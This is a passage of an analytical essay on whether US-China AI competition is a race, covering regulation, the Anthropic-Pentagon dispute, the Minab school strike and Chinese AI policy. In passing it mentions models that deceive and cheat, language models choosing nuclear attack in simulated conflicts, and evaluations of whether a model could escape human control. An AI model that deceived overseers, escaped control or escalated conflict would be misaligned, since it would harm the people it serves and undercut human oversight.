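To judge whether haste makes a country safer, Abiri uses a timetable that Amodei gave the Senate in July 2023. The near term covers about a year, and its main danger is cheap deception and hacking. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. Abiri's remedies are labels that record where a file came from, disclosure of how platforms rank posts, and liability for foreseeable harm. All three need laws, since companies that volunteered to add labels have done so only sporadically. One objection is that a foreign propagandist can use a foreign model that adds no label. Faster development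 also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but that is a weak reason to reject a labelling rule, which would hardly delay a new model.

In the middle term, one to three years out, the main danger is biological weapons. Language models can give amateurs laboratory protocols and help them troubleshoot failed experiments. Abiri wants governments to test models for such abilities, screen orders for synthetic DNA and decide how to control open weights. A government that restricts open weights at home cannot recall those that a developer publishes abroad, so it might accept the drawbacks of a rule and get little protection. DNA screening avoids this weakness because it can catch a dangerous order whichever model helped design it.

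Advocates of speed make their most ambitious case about the long term, when AGI might arrive. They say that democracies must build it first so that autocracies do not set its values. They add that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, and that early movers gain a compounding advantage while discoveries about safety spread to everyone. Abiri replies that a country which races without securing its models will soon lose them to thieves and copiers, so winning would not keep AGI out of autocrats' hands. Abiri adds that researchers already have access to models that deceive and cheat but have not learned how to stop it. Early rules need not halt research, since the ban on chemical weapons did not end work on chemical defence, and biologists who agreed on strict precautions at Asilomar in 1975 went on to decades of productive work.

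The point about theft is the strongest of these, although Abiri supports it carelessly by claiming that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked. Meta published those weights itself, and the model that leaked was the first LLaMA, in 2023. A government in a hurry could also address theft by guarding the weights and regulating nothing else. Access to advanced models may be necessary for solving alignment even if it is not enough. The chemical weapons treaty also binds rivals, so it supports a common rule more than it supports restraint by one country.

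Abiri therefore makes a strong case against dropping rules that cause little delay. The case is weaker against a government that fears requiring long reviews before release when its rivals require none, though that fear is reasonable only if the rivals really have no such reviews.

### Washington's civilian rules

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but did not give officials the power to stop a release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the White House said that the order's "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. A week later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right to revoke it. Abiri quotes him as saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without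 asking whether China would do the same".

China was already doing more, having required security assessments of chatbots offered to the public since August 2023. In its July 2024 platform, six months before R1 was released, the Republican Party had also promised to repeal Biden's order and complained of "Radical Leftwing ideas". Domestic politics explains this repeal better than rivalry does, though rivalry was a respectable reason to give for it.

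The AI Action Plan of July 2025 reflects both motives. The White House asked agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. It also sought to remove references to diversity and climate change from the government's guide to AI risks, a change that would not help America outpace China. But the plan also recommended screening DNA orders and testing frontier models for national security risks. The administration was evidently willing to keep some precautions, especially those it could present as security measures.

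Congress has repeatedly considered blocking state AI laws, as some AI companies had requested, citing competition with China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year block, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing the race. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, although the same party controlled both chambers. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

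The 2026 proposals offered more safety in exchange for overriding state laws. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would block state laws on developing AI models for three years. It would also make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group still thought it did too little, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By the end of that month, Congress looked unlikely to pass any of this before the November elections, according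 to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

These proposals became stricter as the race intensified. If fear of China had determined their content, we would expect them to have become laxer. The Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is also evidence against the idea that Washington always puts speed first.

Meanwhile, California passed its own AI law in September 2025, and New York did the same in December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law covers models deployed in the state, so unlike the state's old cap on capital, it applies to companies wherever they incorporate.

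Competition may still have influenced what these laws contain. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Opponents had warned that it would drive companies away, although Newsom's stated objection was that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how they are used. The laws that passed mostly require documents and reports, which take little time away from development.

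### Europe and China

Citing competitiveness, the European Union has delayed the parts of its AI Act that cover high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting them up to 16 months later. It left in place the duties that already applied to developers of general-purpose models.

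The Commission's worry was mainly economic, and it concerned American companies at least as much as Chinese ones. Abiri notes that it had been asking since April 2025 how to lighten the act's burden on smaller firms. The delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Even a regulator with no foreign competitors might hesitate to enforce a rule before explaining how to satisfy it. The late standards justify waiting until they are ready, but the Commission also proposed lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies, which has more to do with competitiveness.

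In July 2023, China's government loosened its draft rules on generative AI before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the government kept the security assessments and the requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values". These rules burden Chinese developers, but the Communist Party keeps them because it wants control over speech.

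On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The promise is not law, and Chinese regulators have so far paid more attention to what chatbots say than to catastrophic risks. Still, it weakens the claim that American restraint would be pointless because China will never regulate.

Deregulation is mutual, as in Abiri's title, only if each government loosens its rules in response to the others. The sequence of events gives little sign of this, though governments have more clearly borrowed one another's language about the race. China softened its draft in July 2023, and three months later the United States added requirements, which it repealed after a change of president. Europe's delay followed years of worry about slow growth.

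### The Pentagon and its suppliers

Military officials have been more open about trading care for speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. This is close to the Regulation Sacrifice, applied to the government's own use of AI. There is some case for it, since armies have always fought with imperfect weapons and people can also die when a weapon arrives late. But a general preference for speed cannot settle the difficult question of how much imperfection is too much.

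Hegseth also ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", which Anthropic's contract terms did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance that AI makes possible.

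At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic.

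Hegseth's remark about other suppliers describes a race to the bottom among companies. An army that buys only unrestricted models pushes developers to drop their restrictions.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract after the ban. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else.

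The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September. Its two-to-one decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. On this view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

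The judges also drew different conclusions from the facts. Lin noted that a much-cited refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The government's defenders reply that a commander needs to know in advance that a system will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a poor one to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

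Fear of falling behind may well explain Hegseth's memorandum, but not the punishment of Anthropic. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and a government that cared only about winning would not try to stop all its contractors from using them. Trump attacked Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company", and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of it. The episode stems more from political hostility and a dispute over who commands the military than from competition with China.

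The demand for "any lawful use" still matters because it leaves the law and the Pentagon's own policies as the only limits. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. A defence secretary can change that policy without asking Congress.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. At least 123 were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). ProPublica reported that Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence. But within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible.

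The mistake began years before the war. The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base, but satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the military's target database. Reviewers looked at the site several more times without correcting the entry, The Decoder reports.

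American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Claude was part of Maven at the time. Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude the day before, but the government had given itself up to six months to phase it out.

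Accounts differ on what role AI played in the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

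These accounts can all be true. People left the wrong entry in the database, software may have turned it into a recommended target, and a person may have approved the recommendation without knowing the entry was wrong. It is not publicly known whether Claude had any part in selecting the school, how long anyone examined the target, or whether a slower process would have caught the error. The failed reviews before the war are a reason to doubt that a slower process would have helped. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

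The Minab strike is weak evidence that governments lower their standards because of rivals in AI. Iran was an enemy in a war, not a competitor to build the best models. The staff cuts weakened an office for protecting civilians, but the Pentagon could have kept that office at full strength whatever China did. The strike is better evidence of what can go wrong when an army selects targets quickly.

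### What human review costs in time

Maven cut hours of work to seconds, according to journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, as summarised by techyes (2026). An official told Manson that the technology had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and to as many as 5,000 with language models. Unless the number of reviewers grows as fast, people have less time to review each target.

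| Targets a day | Time per target if one person reviews them all without a break | Analysts needed for an hour's review of each, in eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 13 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 125 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 625 |

The one-hour review is an assumption, and a real headquarters would divide the work differently. But a commander who wants more strikes must find more reviewers or accept shorter reviews. A person can confirm in 17 seconds that the database lists a building as a naval facility, but needs longer to find out that it has become a school. A human can therefore approve every strike while the machine makes most of the real decisions, even if nobody orders that change.

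A warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so navies have for decades used guns that can fire automatically. When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone must either act without its operator or abandon its mission. If one side lets its machines attack without waiting for approval, the other may lose more of its forces by waiting, so each has a reason to delegate more. Both then run a higher risk that a machine's mistake will start or widen a fight before their leaders can speak. Abiri cites a Stanford brief on simulated conflicts in which language models sometimes chose a full nuclear attack to de-escalate.

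The Minab building, by contrast, could not move, and an army can check fixed buildings long before it attacks. Surprise matters on the first day of a war, when missile launchers move and commanders hide, but spending an extra hour on the school would have given up very little military advantage.

Maven was also less accurate than human analysts, identifying objects correctly about 60 percent of the time compared with their 84 percent. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The Pentagon figures cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) date from 2024 or earlier, so the current system may do better. However, better object recognition would not have prevented the strike on the school, because the military was wrong about what the building was used for.

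AI could also have helped prevent the strike. Software can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites and flag a new wall or entrance for a person to examine. After Minab, the American command responsible for the Middle East tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This would make strikes safer if commanders used the time saved to examine doubtful targets. They could instead use that time to strike more targets, much as the labs in Gan's model respond to better safety research by moving faster.

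## Whether the contest is a race

A government that plans to win the contest over AI first and write the rules later assumes that it will one day have won, because the word "race" implies a finish line. If the contest has no finish line, a rule postponed until after the win will never be written.

### Three words for a contest

A race has a finish line, competitors ranked by how close they are to it, and a prize for whoever reaches it first, after which everyone can stop.

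An arms race has no finish line. Each side builds weapons because the other does, and they stop only when one runs out of money or both agree on a limit. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described such spirals mathematically between the world wars. In a simplified version of his model, each of two identical countries spends an amount g on weapons for its own reasons and adds k times whatever its rival spends. If k is less than 1, both settle at

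g/(1 − k).

When g is 10 and k is 0.5, each country spends 20. When k is 0.9, each spends 100, although neither had reasons of its own to spend more than 10. When k is 1 or more, spending climbs until something outside the model stops it.

A rivalry is a looser kind of contest than a race or an arms race. Rivals care how they compare on many matters, for as long as both exist. They may compete for a particular prize or build weapons against each other while still trading with each other.

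Whether the contest is called a race, an arms race or a rivalry affects policy. In a race, a competitor can accept dangers until the finish that nobody would accept permanently. In an arms race, both sides can gain from a limit. In a rivalry, a government can weigh the benefits of a lead against its drawbacks, as it does with medicines and power stations. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that Washington should treat AI as a rivalry, and that an American lead is worth having, but not regardless of the drawbacks.

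### The Moon and the missiles

The White House promised in its July 2025 action plan to win in AI "just like we won the space race". The space race had a finish line. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade, and in July 1969 the public watched the landing on television. Scott writes in *Beyond the Space Race* that such milestones gave the public closure. But AI develops continuously, and Scott expects people to recognise AGI gradually, if at all, because they do not agree on what it is.

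Even the goal of landing on the Moon was a political choice. The Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit, so Kennedy picked a goal that would take long enough to reach for the United States to catch up.

The Biden and Trump administrations both said they were in an AI race with China, but they had different goals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many people around President Biden thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sacks was describing market share, which a country can gain one year and lose the next.

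Arbel and Tokson argue that no such place exists. Weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, and software spreads faster, so they expect a lead to bring only a temporary advantage. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They say officials who mean this should say so openly, because few voters would understand "winning the race" as a war of domination.

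Arbel and Tokson consider one exception, recursive self-improvement. If it could turn a lead of a few months into permanent superiority, the contest would have a finish line, though people might recognise it only after someone had crossed it. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes roughly this view, arguing that the advantage of reaching AGI first turns a nuclear-style stalemate into a sprint. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the process down. They wrote in May 2026, four months before Amodei reported that AI was already drastically speeding up AI research, so later events have cast more doubt on this expectation than on any other part of their argument.

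The nuclear build-up is the other usual comparison.

| | Moon landing | Nuclear build-up | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A crew on the Moon and safely home | None | None agreed |
| Who is ahead | Plain to everyone | Countable, with good intelligence | Depends on the measure |
| Prize for being first | Prestige | A monopoly on the bomb for four years | Disputed |
| Other uses | Few | Very few | Most of the economy |

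The United States and the Soviet Union eventually had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads each, far more than either needed to destroy the other. Part of the AI contest resembles that arms race. Armies are building drones that choose their own targets, and each army's progress gives the others a reason to hurry. But CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and predicts many separate arms races rather than a single one between the United States and China. Some uses of AI, such as reading X-rays in a hospital, are not part of any arms race.

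AI is also harder to count than missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two governments could form different views of the balance of power and each go to war expecting to win. The nuclear powers partly avoided this danger of an arms race because they could photograph each other's silos.

The contest as a whole is therefore best described as a rivalry that contains arms races. The companies are closer to a true race than the governments are, because several have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal and rank themselves by how close they think they are to it. They still disagree about how to tell when a company has reached that goal.

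### A security dilemma over chips

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another. The other responds in kind, and both end up less safe. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in its rival's.

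Chips are a good example. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. Many people in China saw this as an attempt to hold back their whole economy. In the summer of 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips had hidden functions, which the company denied. UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency, "from software to silicon and back". If China no longer needs American chips, an American official may think it is preparing for a confrontation and see that as a reason to tighten the restrictions.

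Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The restrictions may not have produced a clear advantage either. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy magazine, judged them at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back.

Washington has not followed this spiral consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. A government in an all-out race would be unlikely to allow such sales.

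Not every such exchange is a security dilemma. If one government intends to dominate the other, the other is right to fear it, and holding back to reassure the would-be aggressor would only help it. Whether restraint is wise depends on what the rival wants, and governments have badly misjudged that before.

### Racing against a mistake

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence soon forecast as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to help revise its estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had more.

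The Kennedy administration expanded its missile forces anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for being so far behind. His successors then built intercontinental missiles so fast that the Soviet Union overtook the United States in numbers around 1970. The American build-up had helped create the gap that Americans feared in 1960.

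The case is an imperfect match for AI. The Soviet leaders were hostile and did want more missiles, so they would probably have built many of them anyway. The Americans were wrong about the speed and the number.

Critics of race talk fear a similar sequence with China. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised the problem early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which assesses the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They thought the narrative had some basis, since research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent and countries such as China were announcing ambitious goals. But they thought the same facts could be framed in ways that encouraged collaboration.

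Arbel and Tokson put the danger more strongly, calling the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Washington spends more because it thinks Beijing is racing, Beijing takes the spending as a sign of hostile intent, and Beijing's response then confirms Washington's belief.

Richardson's arithmetic illustrates how far this can go. Suppose two countries would each spend 20, but one believes the other is spending 40. If k is 0.5 and g is 10, the mistaken country spends 30 and its rival responds with 25, which is more than 20 but still far below 40. If k is 0.9 and g is 2, the correct spending is again 20 each, but the same mistake leads the first country to spend 38 and its rival 36, so the belief nearly comes true. Race talk is therefore much more dangerous when the rival's effort depends mainly on what the other side does than when the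 rival has its own reasons.

China's pursuit of AI is only partly a reaction to the United States. openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* traces the country's enthusiasm for AI to memories of poverty and national humiliation, which no change in American rhetoric would remove. But American restrictions account for a good deal of its drive for domestic chips.

### What China is trying to do

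Ó hÉigeartaigh has since sharpened the criticism, and now calls the story of a race between the two countries for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), and he thinks the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough.

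The official documents largely support him. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to put AI to work in factories, services and government to help an ageing country with a slowing economy. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests usefulness across many industries more than superhuman intelligence. Transformer considers central control of the country's computing power necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to establish it.

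The lack of centralised computing power in China is weaker evidence against a race than it looks. The American government has not centralised computing power either, yet the United States is widely seen as racing. Private companies could run a Chinese race just as they run the American one.

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, have all said they are pursuing AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

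Chinese developers' funding is a better guide than their speeches to whether they are racing, and they have much less of it than the Americans. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, sees Chinese developers racing in other directions, towards cheaper models, wider use and robots. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks an AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

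A shortage of chips may explain part of this modesty. A developer that cannot buy enough computing power has good reason to say that computing power is not the answer, and might change its mind if it could buy more. The state has increased the supply of computing power and data to large and small companies, and is paying for a domestic chip industry. Neither policy requires a belief in AGI, since a country that only wanted better factories would also want its own chips. But both would be useful if China's leaders later decided to pursue AGI.

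On the public evidence, China wants to be strong in AI throughout its economy and to depend on nobody else for the components. It does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but caution that they can judge only what China says and does in public. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. A secret programme is possible, but one on the American scale would need enormous data centres and power stations, which are hard to hide.

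American policymakers tend to ask about China's aims when they have one of two worries. The first is that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. Here China's aims matter less than its ability, because a developer that wants only a cheap and useful model may still build a dangerous one a few months after the leader does. The second worry is that China would not slow down in return. Its aims matter a great deal to that question, because a government that mainly wants productive factories loses little by agreeing to limits on superintelligence.

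### The warning in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on governing frontier AI on 16 November 2026. The essay warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims diverge from what people expect, and that such AI might endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, said no outlet with that much authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

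The essay has limits as evidence about policy, and jacquesthibs points out several of them. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of course by the Party. The essay did not call for slowing down. The Chinese phrase can also mean something looser, such as a burst of intelligence, which need not involve machines that improve themselves beyond anyone's control.

The essay also complicates the claim that China is not racing. For years the best reason to accept that claim was that Beijing did not believe in superintelligence. If the party now takes an intelligence explosion seriously, as its journal suggests, it has a new reason to avoid one, but it could also conclude that it must not let the Americans reach superintelligence first. American thinking moved in that direction after about 2021, when people who feared losing control of AI helped write the first chip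 restrictions. Fear of the technology can lead governments to agree on a common rule or to race faster, depending on whether each expects the other to hold back.

So far, the Chinese response looks more like caution. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Beijing released in September, includes the risks of losing control of AI and of AI's development accelerating itself, as Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Chinese developers published safety reports for only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to an analysis cited in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese developer. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether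 its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of its latest model.

Thorbecke adds a reason to expect this to last. The Party is obsessed with control, so it has little interest in machines that might escape its control. That motive is more reliable because it does not depend on goodwill towards the United States.

### The China argument in lobbying

American companies have used the race with China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified in the Senate after the company had let a consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, collect data on millions of users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese competitors.

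The campaign against SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same argument. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer gives this and many other examples. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's lead. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

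OpenAI has used the argument particularly widely. According to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In its 2025 comments on Trump's action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to let developers train models on copyrighted work, which has no obvious bearing on national survival.

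Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China. Anthropic, which needs chips but does not sell them, says the rivalry calls for stricter export controls. Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both may be sincere, but each company's view of the national interest matches its own commercial interest.

It is hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 had nothing to do with China. In 2025, advertisements supporting the ten-year block on state AI laws warned against letting China "get the upper hand", but the Senate rejected the block almost unanimously.

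### Why an interested speaker can be right

A company that profits from fear of China may still be right about China, but its financial interest changes how much we learn from hearing its claims.

Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese threat with 90 percent probability if the threat were real and 80 percent if it were not. Someone who gave the threat a 50 percent chance before hearing the warning should then raise that estimate to about 53 percent. A listener who learns of the company's interest in giving the warning and concludes that the threat is imaginary makes as large a mistake as one who believes every word, because the warning is still very weak evidence that the threat is real.

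In the missile gap debate, for example, the highest estimates of Soviet missiles came from the US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the money for American ones. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower figures. Satellite photographs, rather than either side's interest, settled the number.

The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. Chinese officials would benefit if Americans stopped worrying about China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Amodei of fear-mongering for saying that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. The article appeared in Global Times, a newspaper that the Communist Party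 controls. One academic it quotes objected that AI governance should not be used to lock in existing advantages. The objection is fair, though it also serves the interests of Chinese developers.

Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) sensibly argues that Amodei's warnings should be taken seriously but not used to justify entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. That means looking for evidence that does not come from the interested party, such as data-centre construction, chip purchases, government budgets and what Chinese officials tell one another.

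### What the rivalry is called

Many people who dislike the word "race" accept most of the concerns of people who use it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that competition between the United States and China is inevitable for now. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who criticises Washington's strategy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine". China could use better AI to find American software flaws, improve its weapons or watch its own citizens more closely, whether or not its leaders have ever thought about AGI. Defenders of current policy can correctly reply that they don't need a finish line to justify staying ahead, but a rivalry with no end point does not justify suspending safety rules until somebody has won.

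Not everyone who calls the contest a race wants it to go faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, writing at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has no doubt that there are races and describes two, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He is alarmed that neither is meaningfully regulated and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

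It is also unclear how much the language changes what people think. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has tracked how often the press presents AI as a competition, but these counts don't measure the effect on readers. There is better evidence that officials and experts notice the language. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a single remark, and the speaker may have had other reasons to make it, but it describes the effect that Arbel and Tokson fear.

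They also claim that cooperation becomes inconceivable if the only question is who crosses the finish line first. Yet some cooperation seemed possible in the autumn of 2026. In September Trump was still saying that whoever wins AI wins, but on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Neither gave details, and China's account of the meeting had one line on the subject.

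## How leadership differs from dominance

A country can be ahead in AI even if the race has no finish line, but being ahead may not give it much power over others. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, use two athletes to distinguish leading, which is a matter of rank, from leadership, which requires followers. Usain Bolt was the world's fastest sprinter for about a decade, but the men he beat did not take instructions from him. Sebastian Coe, who won Olympic gold medals in the 1500 metres in 1980 and 1984, later became president of World Athletics and pushed through reforms that affected every runner. Dominance is closer to being able to force a rival to lose, which neither man could do.

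### Rank, followers and power

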